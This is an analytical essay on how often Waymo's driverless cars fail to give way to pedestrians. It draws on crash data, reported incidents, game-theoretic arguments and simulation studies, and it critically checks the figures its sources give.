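Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) objects that streets in Waymo's cities haven't become safer. Traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. The article calls this a 2.6% rise, but the increase between these counts is 0.4%. City totals are a weak test of Waymo's driving. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo drove about one mile for every 4,400 that human drivers covered. Even a perfect fleet of that size would hardly change a city's total, though Waymo's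 share has grown since.

### Injury rates and rates of giving way

None of these figures measures how often the cars give way, and no operator or regulator appears to publish that. The federal reports cover crashes, so they may omit cases where a car cuts in front of someone on a crosswalk without crashing. Maxwell (2026) reports in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near misses, but the bill failed.

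A car could have an excellent injury record and still often fail to give way. If Waymo's cars met one pedestrian with priority every two miles and failed to give way to 1% of them, they would fail about 1.4 million times over 271.3 million miles. That would be consistent with the seven injury crashes, because most people stop or step back when a car doesn't slow down.

Injuries can also fall for reasons unrelated to giving way. Riggs, an academic, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many human drivers in school zones. A slower car needs less distance to stop and does less harm if it hits someone.

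An operator could use its own recordings to calculate how often its cars fail to give way to pedestrians. It would count the encounters in which a pedestrian had priority, then work out the share in which the pedestrian had to stop, hurry or step back because of the car. It would also have to publish its definition of a waiting pedestrian, since a narrow definition would leave out many of the failures. Researchers already measure how often human drivers give way, but without a comparable figure for AVs, nobody outside the companies can say whether AVs give way more often.

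### Reported failures and near misses

Instead, the public has a collection of incidents. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, December 2024) describes how Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist in San Francisco, would step onto a marked crosswalk near his home to see whether an approaching Waymo car stopped. In one week, he recorded more than a dozen that didn't. That is too many to dismiss as a rare fault, but one person's record at one crosswalk can't establish a rate for the fleet, and the software has changed since.

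A CNN investigation, which Maxwell summarised in June 2026, collected reports of hundreds of incidents from government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and videos on social media. Some were alleged failures to yield to pedestrians. San Francisco residents described close calls involving schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. The total also includes cars that entered construction zones, drove into floods or got in the way of emergency crews, so it doesn't show how many incidents happened at crossings.

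Waymo told CNN that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. This is true of the incidents CNN found, but it doesn't show how often the cars fail to give way. Few people complain to the city when a car makes them step back onto the kerb. On the other hand, driverless cars attract attention, so people may report one for something they would ignore in a human driver.

Even a single encounter can be hard to classify, as a disputed incident in San Francisco's Noe Valley shows. On 28 August 2026, a father was crossing Sanchez Street with his two-year-old daughter when she fell. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) relays both accounts of the incident from the San Francisco Chronicle.

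According to the father, a Waymo car that had been waiting at a stop sign began to move into the junction just as the girl stumbled. He ran forward with her stroller and put himself between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. He said the car seemed to have detected them and was displaying a yielding signal, but he didn't wait to find out whether it would stop. He believes his daughter could easily have been killed. Waymo says the car's sensors had detected the pedestrians and it had already stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it.

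The distance alone doesn't show that the car was close to hitting her. A car that has just pulled away might be moving at 2 m/s. With a half-second brake delay and gentle braking, it would stop in two metres. Even at 4.9 m/s, it could make an emergency stop in the remaining four metres. Synchronised video and vehicle data could show whether the car stopped before the father stepped in.

They would not settle whether the car should have moved off while a small child was still on the crosswalk. If its software predicted that the pair would be clear by the time the car arrived, the fall made that prediction wrong. The car may then have done well to stop, but a more patient driver would not have needed to. The father's fear also matters in itself. He couldn't tell what the car would do, even though it was displaying a signal meant to show him.

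### Hit from behind while giving way

A car that gives way can lead to a crash behind it. In Denver in August 2026, a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo car that the company says was yielding to a pedestrian. Metzger (2026) reports in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* that police cited the human driver for following too closely. Maxwell, citing CBS News, writes that in what appears to be the same event, an empty Waymo car stopped suddenly in the middle of the street and set off a chain-reaction crash among three human-driven vehicles.

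Both descriptions can be true, since a car can stop suddenly because someone is crossing. The driver behind needs a much larger gap if the AV brakes hard than if it brakes gently. Police can blame the following driver either way, but the crash could be less likely if the AV detected the pedestrian earlier.

When a car stops for a pedestrian and is hit from behind, Teoh and colleagues classify the crash as front-to-rear, not as a pedestrian crash, because nothing touched the pedestrian. Pedestrian crash figures therefore omit this harm. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in its human benchmark. The published totals don't show how many of them followed a stop for a pedestrian.

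In Teoh and colleagues' study, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo cars 40% less often per mile than human-driven ones. The confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so it only just includes no difference. Rear-end crashes still make up a large share of Waymo's crashes because its other crashes have fallen even more.

Jang compared types of crash across all the American operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck from behind about eight times as often as they struck the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Careful driving would produce this difference, but so would a habit of braking abruptly, because the cars would be struck more often.

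Jang considers this possibility and finds no sign of it. AVs were stationary at the moment of impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. But these figures don't rule out abrupt braking, since a car that brakes sharply may be struck while still moving. A better test would compare how hard AVs and human-driven vehicles were braking in the seconds before impact.

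### Crossing in front of a car that always stops

Always giving way may create another problem, because people who know that an AV will stop may walk out in front of it whenever they like. The urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball made this argument in 2018 using the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both want to avoid a crash.

The table gives an illustrative version. Each pair of numbers shows the pedestrian's outcome first, then the car's. Waiting subtracts five points, and a collision subtracts 1,000.

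| | Car stops | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 0, −5 | −1,000, −1,000 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −5, −5 | −5, 0 |

The game has two stable outcomes in which each side's choice is certain. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car stops, or the pedestrian waits and the car drives on. These outcomes are stable because neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

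The pedestrian's best choice depends on the chance that the car won't stop. A pedestrian who waits loses five points. One who crosses loses, on average, 1,000 points multiplied by that chance, so crossing is better if the chance is below 1 in 200. A human driver may be drunk or looking at a phone, so a sensible pedestrian might judge the risk to be higher than that and wait. If an AV's software always stops the car, the risk is close to zero, so the pedestrian crosses every time and the car loses five points.

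Millard-Ball concluded from this that walking in cities could become easier and more pleasant, but that AVs would be slow there, which might make people less willing to use them.

The robotics researchers Fanta Camara and Charles Fox, with colleagues, extended the single choice to a sequence in which the car and the pedestrian approach the same spot and repeatedly choose whether to slow down. They concluded that the car needs to keep some small chance of not giving way, or pedestrians will take advantage of it every time. The simple table has a similar third solution, in which each side refuses to give way in 1 of 200 encounters. Both would refuse, and collide, in 1 of 40,000.

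No company could defend programming a car to occasionally drive at people. Camara and Fox later studied a milder deterrent, in which the car comes close enough to make the pedestrian uncomfortable. But this would also be intimidation if the pedestrian had priority.

The argument is weaker for a turning car than for one driving along a main road. The law already gives pedestrians priority at the side road, so a pedestrian who crosses while the car stops is using the rule as intended. The strategic problem mainly concerns people who cross without priority, such as against a red light. They would also risk being hit if they stepped out within the car's stopping distance, because no driving policy could stop it in time.

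Lawful crossing can still cause long delays if people stop leaving gaps for cars. Suppose pedestrians arrive at random and a turning car needs six seconds in which nobody new steps out. The car waits about two seconds on average if one pedestrian arrives every ten seconds, 32 seconds if one arrives every two seconds, and more than six minutes if one arrives every second. Human drivers get through by edging forward until somebody lets them go. An AV that never does this might need a traffic light or a different route.

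### How pedestrians respond to AVs

The available observations mostly show people being more careful around AVs. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reviews observational studies in which people often hesitated because they couldn't tell what an AV was going to do, and field experiments in which they often waited for a clear sign, such as the car slowing down, before they crossed. A virtual-reality study found that people trusted AVs more when the cars drove defensively. This gives the game-theoretic argument some support, because people who trust a car to stop have less reason to wait for it.

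Pu and colleagues also analysed road data from Argoverse 2, a set of recordings from six American cities. They compared 411 close encounters between pedestrians and the recording car, which they label an AV, with 411 involving other vehicles. Pedestrians near the AV averaged 1.08 m/s, compared with 1.28 m/s near other vehicles. They also responded sooner to changes in the AV's movement, typically within 0.4 to 0.8 seconds.

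These differences come from real streets, but they may not be responses to automation. The "AV" was a test car covered in visible sensors, and it was labelled an AV whether or not software was driving at the time. People may have slowed down because the car looked strange.

The measurements also look unreliable. The average recorded acceleration of pedestrians was 2.91 m/s² near other vehicles, close to a top sprinter's, but 1.38 m/s² near the test car. Tracking errors probably explain much of this gap, and they could also distort the comparison of reaction times.

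The study's figures on who gives way come from simulation. Pu and colleagues trained one model on pedestrians' recorded encounters with the test car and another on their encounters with other vehicles, then used both to simulate many more encounters. The simulated pedestrians gave way to AVs more often than to human-driven cars, and had fewer conflicts with AVs. The game of chicken predicts the opposite, but the models can only repeat and extend patterns in the recordings, including any errors.

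The models also behaved oddly outside their training. When the researchers put the model trained on other vehicles into encounters with the test car, its pedestrians averaged 2.17 m/s, twice the speed of the real people and faster than most people walk. In the reverse test, the average speed fell by 6%, from 1.28 to 1.20 m/s, although the paper's text gives the drop as 14.7%.

*Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), another simulation study by the same group, examines the effect of vehicle speed. The researchers trained simulated drivers and pedestrians on 336 real encounters filmed by drones, then generated 198,157 more in CARLA. Conflicts became more common as vehicle speed rose. Pedestrians gave way more often when the vehicle was faster or closer, which the researchers say matches real-world observations.

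If people on real streets behave this way, a car can take priority from a pedestrian just by approaching quickly. A controller that holds its speed until the last moment when it can still stop gently might never have to brake, because the pedestrian would give up and wait. The encounter would not appear in crash statistics, and it might not appear in a simple count of conflicts either.

Millard-Ball's prediction concerns what people do once they have learned that the cars always stop, so the road observations don't disprove it. San Francisco would be a good place to test it, because many residents now meet driverless cars regularly. Researchers could film the same crossings each year and measure whether people step out at shorter gaps in front of AVs than other cars. But as long as residents report driverless cars that fail to yield, they have good reason to keep checking before they cross.
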